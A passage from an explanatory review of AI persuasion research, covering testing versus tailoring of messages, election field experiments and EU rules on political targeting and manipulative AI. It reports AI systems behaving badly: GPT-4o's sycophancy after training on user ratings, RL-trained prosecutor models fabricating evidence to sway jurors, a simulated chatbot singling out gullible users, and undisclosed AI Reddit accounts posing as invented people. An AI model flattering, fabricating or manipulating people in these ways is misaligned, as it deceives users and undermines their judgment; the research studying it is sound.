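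Because Williams and colleagues decided beforehand that some users would reward harmful replies, their experiment shows that training can find and exploit differences in which messages work on which people, but not how large those differences are among real people. They argue that a small minority of such users is plausible and is enough for training to have this effect. They also explain why ratings from users are riskier than ratings from paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on average, whereas a conversation with a user contains many clues about that user.

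### What happened with real ratings

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to please users by agreeing with them.

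The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. People sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Stored memories about users also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so generally. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

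OpenAI had also run an A/B test before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A short A/B test can't detect harm that takes weeks to appear, and people who enjoy flattery won't report it as a fault.

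A habit of agreeing is a generic rule that the model follows with everybody, but it produces different text for different people. Someone who wants to quit their job and someone who thinks quitting would be foolish can both hear that they are right. This is tailoring by the definition used here, and it came from training on a whole population's reactions. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say that the model singled out susceptible users, as happened in the simulation, or that its flattery changed anyone's opinions.

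Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions, much as it trained its ad-writing model on clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the chatbot's replies users would give a heart, then used it to train the chatbot. In a live A/B test with at least a million user messages per version, the most strongly trained version received 28 percent more hearts, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The increases were greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

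As a side effect, the training also taught the model to end chats, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant one. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 percent, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone. They didn't test whether the model had learned to treat different people differently, and hearts don't measure whether people changed their opinions.

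### When the reward is a changed mind

Researchers have since trained models directly on changes in belief, mostly with simulated listeners. They use reinforcement learning, which scores each of a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror played by a larger model. Its reward was essentially the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. Before training, the smallest prosecutor could move a stubborn juror from 10 percent to about 59 percent. After 100 training steps, it reached about 96 percent, and its fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

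The prosecutors fabricated more when the juror was harder to convince. After training with a neutral juror, they used false information in 73 percent of cases, compared with nearly all cases after training with a stubborn one. A persuader trained with both kinds of juror might learn to use false information only with the stubborn ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

Deducting points for manipulative strategies cut their use by more than half but also made the prosecutor less persuasive. Training the prosecutor to recognize its own fabrications made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still made false claims, and it used manipulative strategies about as often as before.

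Real people may reward fabrication less than the simulated juror did. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, making things up did not increase persuasion, and using the reward model reduced accuracy only slightly. But that reward model only chose among drafts, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model that writes them, so the drafts themselves can move much further from honest argument.

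Other work tests whether a persuader can learn to judge what its listener is thinking. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated listeners who resisted for one of four reasons: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. The persuader had to work out the reason from the conversation. After each turn, the team asked a copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was becoming more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader for any increase in the probability of "yes".

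In 120 new scenarios, listeners fully accepted the persuader's proposal 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version trained without these questions and 25.8 percent for the best untrained model. These comparisons show that more frequent feedback helps, but not how much of the gain came from reading the listener, because a generally better technique could also produce it. A company also can't look up a human's probability of saying "yes", so it would have to keep interrupting the conversation with questions.

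*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) compares persuaders with and without information about the listener's personality. The system asks for donations to Save the Children. At each turn, it re-estimates the listener's personality as a list of 81 numbers and uses the estimate to choose among 27 strategies. Versions with the estimate generally earned higher rewards.

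However, the donors were simulated, so no one donated anything. Small statistical models predicted the rewards from the text. When the team checked these models against real conversations, they explained only 1.5 percent of the variance in agreement and 15.5 percent of the variance in donations. The simulated donors also had no fixed personality to discover. In the paper's sample conversation, the donor mixes up the roles and asks the fundraiser whether $2 would "feel comfortable". The higher rewards show that the system can use personality estimates within its own simulation, but they are weak evidence about human donors.

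### Why simulated listeners can't settle the question

A simulation can measure the gains from tailoring only if it reproduces how differently real people respond to the same message. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in Britain rate their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments about them. They also had six language models play each participant, using that person's demographics, personality and starting opinion.

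The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and they failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Adding demographics and personality did not consistently help. The people also disagreed with each other more than the simulated readers did about which comments were convincing. In terms of the formula, the simulated public had too little person-by-message variation, so a test on it could understate the value of tailoring. Williams and Liu avoided that problem by writing the differences into their simulated users, but the size of the benefit then depends on the differences they wrote in.

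A persuader can also learn the wrong lessons from a simulated listener. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of which arguments change minds. Their agreement was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion among real people, both in their own data and in Salvi's debates. This is only a correlation, but a persuader that practised on language models could easily learn to cite experts to people who are put off by it.

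Moore and colleagues also asked people for their opinion after every turn. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Ordinary simulated listeners didn't reproduce these patterns. When the team replaced them with a listener that tracked several connected beliefs, the ranking of the persuaders changed. So we can't rely on a simulation to identify even the best generic persuader.

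### What months of conversation could add

In the 2025 experiments, personal data added 0.43 points after a single nine-minute conversation. Supporters of tailoring can fairly say that one conversation is too little to judge it by. A chatbot that someone uses every day could learn over months which explanations they accept, whom they trust and when they are in a mood to listen.

*Personalized to Persuade* notes that commercial assistants already store memories about their users. *MERIT* (2026) describes how a persuader designed to sell insurance could use such memories. It records how well logical, emotional and other strategies have worked on each simulated customer, and carries this record over to later conversations.

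Better information could make tailoring much more effective. In the worked example, adding tailoring to testing gains 0.23 points if half of the person-by-message variance can be predicted, compared with 0.05 points if only a tenth can. People may also grow attached to a chatbot and become less wary of it. The hearts that Meta's users gave for companionship suggest that such conversations affect people emotionally. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, mention a man who became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. This happened over 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, 2,000 times the length of a typical conversation in the 2025 experiments.

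It is still mostly an expectation that a chatbot will become more persuasive as it learns about a user. One man's delusion can't show whether the chatbot's knowledge of him mattered or whether 300 hours of generic flattery would have had the same effect. Even a chatbot with no memory has more chances to repeat itself over long use. The effect of a single conversation had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again months later. Daily conversations could keep renewing the effect, but that would be an advantage of frequent contact. To measure what tailoring adds, researchers would have to compare tailored conversations with equally frequent generic ones.

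Researchers have shown that personal histories contain useful information and that models respond to it. In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted which arguments would persuade particular Reddit users. Selecting and summarizing relevant parts of each user's past activity raised a standard accuracy score from 33 to 47 percent. However, the model may partly have learned who is easy to persuade rather than which arguments suit each person, and nobody used its predictions to persuade anyone.

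Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. They asked several models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without these histories, and measured how often the models took the user's side. A memory profile of the user raised that rate by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1, the newest model they tested, showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also reports that memory systems may increase sycophancy. Neither result shows that memory makes a model better at changing minds, and a model that agrees with its user more may do worse at arguing for something the user opposes.

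### Heart rate and pupils

Wearable devices could give a chatbot information that users never state. In *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size at every turn. During the first two conversations, participants didn't know the chatbot could get these data.

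In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. After the researchers told them about the sensing, the gap shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. On average, they moved 0.57 points further on the seven-point scale when the chatbot had the data.

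The difference is equivalent to about 9.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, more than the whole effect of a typical conversation in the 2025 experiments. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The model also received either both the data and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, or neither, so the study can't separate their effects. With both, the model asked fewer questions and made more direct statements. If people find a more assertive chatbot more persuasive, the same instructions would work without a headset. Researchers could test this by giving the chatbot the same instructions every time but sometimes sending it another participant's heartbeat.

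## Do these effects appear outside survey experiments?

Unlike participants in a paid survey, voters can bin a leaflet, scroll past an advert or ignore a text message. Researchers run field experiments, in which they send messages to people in their ordinary lives, to measure how much of the effect remains under these conditions.

Carnes and Henderson (2025), in *Not Getting the Message on Climate?*, tested the same messages in a real mailing and then in a survey. A non-profit group that promotes conservative solutions to climate change mailed cards with messages drawn from earlier survey experiments, but the cards had no effect on key climate attitudes. Identical cards shown in the later survey did change attitudes, but only when participants had to pay attention to them. In another real mailing, cards with eye-catching scratch-off panels did no better than ordinary ones.

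A message's average effect on everyone who receives it is the share who pay attention times the effect on those people. In the worked example, testing ten adverts gained 0.54 points, and tailoring added another 0.05. If only one recipient in ten pays attention, these gains fall to 0.054 and 0.005 points. Both are tiny, but the gain from testing is still about ten times the gain from tailoring.

The comparison changes if one of the methods also gets more people to pay attention. Suppose personalizing a message raises the share of people who read it from 10 to 12 percent. If the effect on each reader is 1.74 points, the extra readers add about 0.035 points to the overall effect, seven times what tailoring adds by making the message more convincing. Using personal data raised clicks on Alibaba's homepage and on Facebook adverts. But testing can raise clicks too. One Upworthy headline drew more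 than four times as many clicks as another for the same article.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach usually matters more than either method. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Consistent with this, even the simulated Senate campaign with $5 million found an advert only about 1.8 times as effective as the average.

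### Two experiments during the 2020 election

Field experiments on political advertising had mostly found effects close to zero, but they had used small doses. The pollster Mark Mellman compared them to judging the effect of potato chips on health by feeding people a single chip. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) answered that objection by testing a whole campaign in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*.

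Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on adverts against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters whose support for Trump its models rated as middling, and left a random control group of them off its targeting lists. The people it reached saw its adverts an average of 754 times. Turnout in public records was 0.06 percentage points lower among targeted voters than in the control group, a difference well within the range of chance.

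The adverts may have had opposite effects on the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Neither change is very certain on its own, but chance would produce a gap of at least 0.7 points between the groups only about one time in 28. Facebook could match only 60 percent of the targeted voters to accounts, so the gap among those who saw the adverts may have been nearer 1.2 points. The campaign cost $2.68 per person targeted, or about $670 for each extra Biden-leaning voter who turned out. This doesn't count any votes the adverts changed, because public records don't show how people voted.

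In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) had Meta replace all political adverts in some users' feeds with other adverts for the six weeks before the election. The study covered 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political adverts a week. Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

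Adverts can be good value for a campaign even if their effect is too small to detect among tens of thousands of people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that these adverts won each party about 2 net votes per 100 of its own supporters on Facebook, although the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 4. The presidential adverts behind that estimate cost $1.39 per person, or about $70 per vote, compared with $170 for television in a study they cite. Five earlier field trials of online adverts were even less precise, and none could rule out an effect of zero.

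Few of the adverts were designed to change minds. Among presidential adverts, 46 percent asked for donations and 26 percent were designed to persuade. Most went to people who already supported the party, and independents saw the fewest.

Another group of Facebook users lost only "list-targeted" adverts, which go to people on a list the campaign has uploaded, to visitors to its website, or to people Facebook's algorithm classes as similar to them. These made up 62 percent of the political adverts people normally saw. Here too, Allcott and colleagues found no reliable effects. They did find a small shift in votes towards Trump in this group, but it was not significant once they allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested, and it didn't appear when Meta removed every political advert.

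This is mainly a test of audience selection, although newspapers would probably call it microtargeting. A campaign can choose its audience and still send the same advert to everyone on its list. Acronym's campaign doesn't separate the methods either, because the experiment compared the full set of 536 different adverts with no adverts.

### Voters who agreed to talk to a chatbot

The best-known AI trials during real elections appeared in *Nature* in December 2025. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

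Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the American conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The 2016 television adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings of candidates by about 1.2 points on the same kind of scale. The conversations in Massachusetts had an effect of more than 10 points, which fits the idea that people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar subjects.

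The elections were real, but Nature Asia (2025) points out that the researchers recruited the participants, who knew the AI would try to persuade them. The model also had instructions to fit its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. The headline effects can't show how much this tailoring contributed without a comparison group that got generic arguments.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks and chose what to talk about. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the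 single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When people had to answer yes or no, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

The difference could come largely from how rarely people bring up economic policy. If one user in ten had got into a conversation as persuasive as the open one, and the rest had never mentioned the subject, the average effect would have been 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the 0.034 that Kalla found. Or the subject may have come up often, but the brief, disguised arguments may have had little effect. The true effect could also be zero, because with three groups of about 1,000 people, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

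In either case, the result weakens the expectation that months of contact will make a chatbot a powerful political persuader. It doesn't rule out that a chatbot could become one by studying its user and steering the conversation towards its political topic. Kalla's chatbot waited for an opportunity to raise its topic, and the experiment didn't compare tailored with generic arguments.

### The secret trial on Reddit

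Researchers at the University of Zurich compared tailored with generic replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users were free to ignore the replies, which came from AI-run accounts that were not identified as AI.

When the trial came to light in 2025, critics condemned it for deceiving the forum's users and enrolling them without their consent. The identities the AI assumed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialized in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought. After the backlash, the researchers dropped their plans to publish, so there is no published estimate of how much tailoring added.

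Linch reports that the accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors had rated arguments by the same model at about the 78th percentile. Linch regards the trial as unethical but thinks the accounts' lying made it more realistic, since anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would also lie.

If the ranking is right, AI can persuade people who are free to scroll past it. But these people had asked for counterarguments, so they were about as willing an audience as can be found online. The invented life stories may also have persuaded them as much as the arguments did.

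### The dispute over the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI models persuade people better than expert humans do in experiments, but sees no sign of this outside them. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the November midterms. Republican groups did about 90 percent of the spending, and the party lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

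This is weak evidence about persuasion by AI. Using AI to help make an advert may lower its cost without improving its argument. Republicans might have lost by more without the adverts. Polls can also be off by four points for many reasons, such as a wrong estimate of who will vote, and an error that large would hide an effect of a few tenths of a point.

Tadepalli's examples from foreign propaganda are stronger. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five operations, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The operations failed to find an audience, but that doesn't show how persuasive their posts would have been to people who read them.

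*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) had already suggested two reasons for such a gap. The first is that getting someone's attention is difficult, and the results from Carnes and Henderson's postcards and Kalla's chatbot both support this. The second, which Simon considers an even harder problem, is that people who already have an opinion are difficult to move. The evidence for this is mixed. Lin and colleagues' chatbots had their largest effects on people who initially opposed the candidate, but they moved opinions of famous politicians much less than opinions on psychedelics. Tadepalli adds that people willing to join such a study may not hold their views very strongly.

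Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the conversation's near-zero cost would suggest.

The texting campaigns of 2026 test both writers' arguments more directly. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a growing number of campaigns texted voters using language models loaded with approved material. The models could hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters cared about, and they sometimes tried to change voters' minds. *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that campaigns had taught to sound like the candidate. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West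 Virginia, used this kind of bot. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but hoped the texts would make people feel heard.

Tadepalli reports that only 1.7 percent of the voters texted in one campaign replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply and at most 3,400 would stay that long. Even an hour of texting may contain only a few messages.

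Suppose each of the 17,000 moved by 10 points, a little more than in a typical conversation in the 2025 experiments. The average shift across the million would be 0.17 points. Instructions that made the model 27 percent more persuasive, as the best ones did in 2025, would add about 0.05 points. Personal data, at 0.43 points per conversation, would add 0.007. Getting twice as many people to reply would add 0.17, provided the additional people were as persuadable as the first group. A campaign would therefore gain most by improving its opening text, either by testing many versions or by mentioning something the voter cares about.

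The low reply rate supports Simon's argument about attention, but it doesn't show that the conversations failed, because nobody compared the opinions of voters who got the texts with those of a random group who didn't. Even AISI, which helped run the largest experiments on AI persuasion, describes the real-world impact as uncertain. Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. That is a reasonable guess about AI's present influence, but if the main obstacle is attention, its influence could grow quickly once people start the conversations themselves.

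Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that some campaigns are already trying to shape what chatbots tell voters about candidates. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, believes candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention. But the campaign doesn't know who is asking, so it can only supply material that works for people in general, and any tailoring would come from the chatbot.

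The midterms did little to test mass tailoring either. The Republican strategist Sara Fagen predicts that campaigns will one day press a button and send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns", though probably not as soon as 2028 (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike*).

### A field experiment that could separate the two methods

A field experiment using ordinary adverts would have to be enormous to compare testing with tailoring. Suppose a campaign measures the effect with a yes-or-no question and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.54-point gain from testing. It needs about 134,000 people in each group if everyone gives the advert their attention, and 13 million if only one in ten does. At that lower level of attention, detecting the further 0.05 points from tailoring would take more than a billion people per group, several times the population of the United States. Even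 if both methods worked exactly as the formula predicts, no election result or feasible advertising trial would show which was stronger.

Conversations are more promising, because the effects on people who take part are larger. A campaign could run the experiment in two stages:

1. It sends everyone the same opening text and waits for replies.
2. It randomly assigns those who reply to a conversation about where to vote, one with an arbitrary persuasive strategy, one with the best generic strategy from earlier tests, or one that also uses the campaign's data about the person.
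3. A few weeks later, a survey company with no visible link to the campaign asks all of them for their opinions.

Because the random assignment comes after the reply, people who ignore the text don't dilute the comparison. If opinions typically lie 30 points from the average on a 0-to-100 scale, detecting a 2-point advantage for tailoring would take about 3,500 people in each group. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the experiment would have to text about 830,000 voters, which a national campaign could manage. Detecting an advantage of 0.43 points would take some 18 million texts. Both estimates assume that everyone who replies also answers the survey, so the real numbers would be higher. Asking for people's opinions beforehand would reduce the number of texts needed, but would limit the experiment to people willing to take two surveys.

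This design can't show whether tailoring gets more people to reply. To test that, the campaign would also have to randomize the opening text, sending some voters the version that had drawn the most replies in earlier tests and others a version based on their own data. It would then have to survey a random sample of everyone it texted, including those who never replied. If it surveyed only the people who replied, a text that attracted easily persuaded voters would seem more persuasive than it was.

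With one change, Kalla's experiment could answer the same question for long-term use. Some people would get a chatbot that uses the best generic arguments whenever the subject comes up, and others would get one that also uses what it has learned about them over the eight weeks. Both chatbots would have to follow the same rule about when to raise the subject, because otherwise the tailored one might be more persuasive only because it argues more often.

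## What does each source of power imply for risk and for rules?

Lawmakers and AI companies are already writing rules about persuasion without results from experiments like these. They can still compare testing and tailoring by asking who can use each one, what it requires, how visible it is and whom it could harm.

### Who gains, and who gets hurt

Testing favours senders with money and reach. In the Senate simulation, five times the budget brought almost ten times the gain from testing. Platforms have an even larger advantage because they can experiment on millions of users and record every click.

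A reward model weakens that advantage, because anyone with a copy can use it. The one trained on 56,283 conversations made a small open model about as persuasive as a far larger commercial one. That many conversations would cost about $140,000 at the $2.50 per respondent assumed in the Senate simulation. Nine-minute conversations probably cost more, but a national party or a propaganda agency could afford several times that sum.

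Tailoring favours whoever holds data on individuals. An American campaign can often look up a voter's party in public records, and Tappin's experiment suggests that one such trait may be enough. Platforms and chatbot companies, whose users describe their own lives to them, hold the most detailed profiles. But matching messages to people by their measured responses requires a large experiment first, so a sender who can do this well is usually also able to test messages well.

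The two methods also differ in how much privacy law can restrain them. A campaign that tests ten adverts on a paid survey panel and broadcasts the most persuasive one needs no information about the millions of people who will see it.

Opponents and journalists can see a television advert and answer it. Carrella and colleagues point out that only the sender and the recipient see a tailored message, so a party could promise opposite things to different voters. They also mention the allegation that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign showed Black voters adverts about Hillary Clinton's past remarks to discourage them from voting.

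Generic messages can be just as private, though. A chatbot using the best generic strategy still talks to each person alone, so nobody else sees any false claims it makes. Much of the testing is also hidden. The public sees the winning advert, but not the ones that lost or the outcome the sender was trying to increase.

Average effects can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a test has 10,000 people per group, 2 percent of them are vulnerable, and a message shifts those 200 people by 10 points in a harmful direction. The average moves by only 0.2 points, well within the typical error of 0.7. Even if the analysts knew who the 200 were, their estimate for that group would typically be off by 5 points.

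A generic message can therefore harm a minority and still perform best in its test. A company could use tailoring to protect these people by sending them something else, or to target them, as the simulated therapy chatbot did with its most gullible users. A company that deletes all personal data can do neither, but it also can't check whether its messages harm a vulnerable group.

### Which laws reach which method

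In the European Union (EU), a regulation covers political advertising, the AI Act governs AI systems in general, and the Digital Services Act governs online platforms. In the United States, the main rule on consent to experiments is the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. The table gives an interpretation of how far each rule applies.

| Rule | Message testing | Tailoring |
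|---|---|---|
| EU political advertising regulation | Mostly not | Yes, in online political adverts |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Only if the technique is manipulative and likely to cause significant harm | On the same condition |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if a large platform's system creates a risk to society | Yes, and it bans adverts based on profiling with sensitive data |
| Common Rule | Only in federally supported research | Only in federally supported research |

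### The EU's limits on political targeting

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It defines targeting as using personal data to address a political advert only to certain people, or to exclude them. This definition describes audience selection, but it catches tailoring too, because a sender who wants to show different adverts to different groups has to direct each advert to its own group. Online, this is legal only under the following conditions:

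- Whoever controls the data collected it from the person concerned.
- That person explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The technique doesn't involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

The third condition applies even when people consent. According to the regulation's preamble, classifying people by their presumed political beliefs counts as using sensitive data even if the guess is wrong. The law therefore forbids matching online adverts to a person's party, one of the most useful traits a campaign could pick, but allows matching them to age with consent.

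How much persuasive power a campaign would lose without tailoring depends on which evidence you believe. In the worked example, a campaign that tests and tailors has an effect of about 1.8 points, and without tailoring it would lose 0.05 points, or 3 percent. If matching adverts to one trait makes them 70 percent more persuasive than the best generic advert, as Tappin's team estimated, the campaign would lose about 41 percent of its effect.

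The regulation does not govern what adverts say, so it leaves message testing largely unrestricted. A campaign can still find its best argument in a survey and show it to everyone. Testing on a platform is a harder case, because the same conditions apply to "ad-delivery techniques", which use personal data automatically to increase an advert's reach. Facebook's predictions of who will respond to an advert clearly qualify, but a system that only counted clicks on each version and then showed everyone the most popular one might not.

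The disclosure rules also cover targeting more fully than testing. Anyone who targets a political advert online must tell recipients which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data were used and whether AI was involved, and must publish a yearly risk assessment. No similar rule requires a campaign to disclose how many versions it tested or what it was trying to maximize.

This scheme doesn't clearly cover chatbots. The definition of political advertising includes messages a party produces in-house, so messages from a party's own texting bot probably count. It is less clear whether the bot is "targeting" a voter when it talks about small bakeries after the voter mentions the local bakery.

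### What happened when the platforms left

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) wrote that Google couldn't reliably identify political adverts under such a broad definition, lacked dependable data on elections in 27 countries, and might receive technical guidance only months before the deadline. Meta also complained about complexity in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), but it objected to the targeting limits themselves, calling them a threat to "the principles of personalized advertising". Meta's ban took effect on 6 October 2025.

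A law that permits generic adverts thus led two of the largest sellers of online advertising to stop carrying them. Campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters and to run advertising experiments on those platforms. They can still post for free, and feeds that spread the posts with the most reactions work as a kind of continuous message test, which benefits the party with the most followers most.

Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of online political adverts helped the far right. The group, which campaigns for transparency in political advertising, counts about €14 million spent on online adverts in the three months before Germany's federal election of February 2025. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of spending on the major platforms, and the Greens for about ten times as much. Without the adverts,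 the group says, parties that do well in algorithmic feeds gained ground, and this probably helped shape the result of the Saxony-Anhalt state election in September 2026.

The spending figures show who used adverts, but not what the adverts achieved. Allcott and colleagues estimated that American presidential adverts cost $70 per vote. At that rate, €14 million would buy about 200,000 votes, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 50 million cast in 2025. Part of that effect would cancel out because rival parties were all advertising.

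The group's complaint about transparency is stronger, because paid adverts came with a named sponsor and a public archive, and influencers' posts generally don't. Dachwitz (2026), in *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, is less gloomy about campaigning in eastern Germany. Without platform adverts, it seemed more varied rather than poorer, though the feeds, which reward populism, had become more important.

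The adverts haven't disappeared completely, either. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political adverts in the 50 days before Hungary's election in April 2026. Meta kept removing individual adverts, but in 96 percent of observed cases the page had an identical one running by the next day. At one point, 17 adverts for the same video were running. Google removed none of the 15 adverts that monitors reported to it.

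The Hungarian page promoted just five AI-generated videos, so its operators were relying on repetition. Limits on personal data would do little against such a campaign, even if platforms enforced them perfectly.

The EU is still building the public archive that was supposed to accompany the rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that a pilot version opened for voluntary use on 12 October 2026, showing who paid for each advert and how much. According to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), Commissioner Michael McGrath was due to review early experience of the regulation with interested groups three weeks later, partly to make the law clearer and compliance easier.

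### The ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025, whether or not they use personal data. Its main ban applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

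Most of the methods that worked best in the experiments would pass this test. A chatbot that gives a voter 25 accurate claims about rail policy does not impair the voter's judgment. If a quarter of the claims are false, the chatbot has misled the voter, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique was deceptive in the Act's sense and that a changed opinion about railways is a significant harm. The Act's preamble also says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

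A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This excludes gullibility and dependence on the chatbot, the traits that the simulated therapy chatbot exploited. The main ban might apply, since it covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. But the developers of such a chatbot could argue that nothing it did was "purposefully" manipulative, because they had only trained it to get good ratings.

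The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence voters as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight once those provisions apply. A chatbot built to win votes falls into this class even if it has no information about the voter, so the Act covers some of the generic persuasion that the advertising regulation does not cover. Tools that only help to organize a campaign, and whose output voters never see directly, are exempt.

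### Experiments that nobody agreed to

Companies can run most A/B tests without asking participants for consent. When critics objected to Facebook's emotional contagion study in 2014, the journal that had published it noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. European data protection law requires a legal ground for using identifiable data, but consent is only one of several, and the law doesn't require an ethics review.

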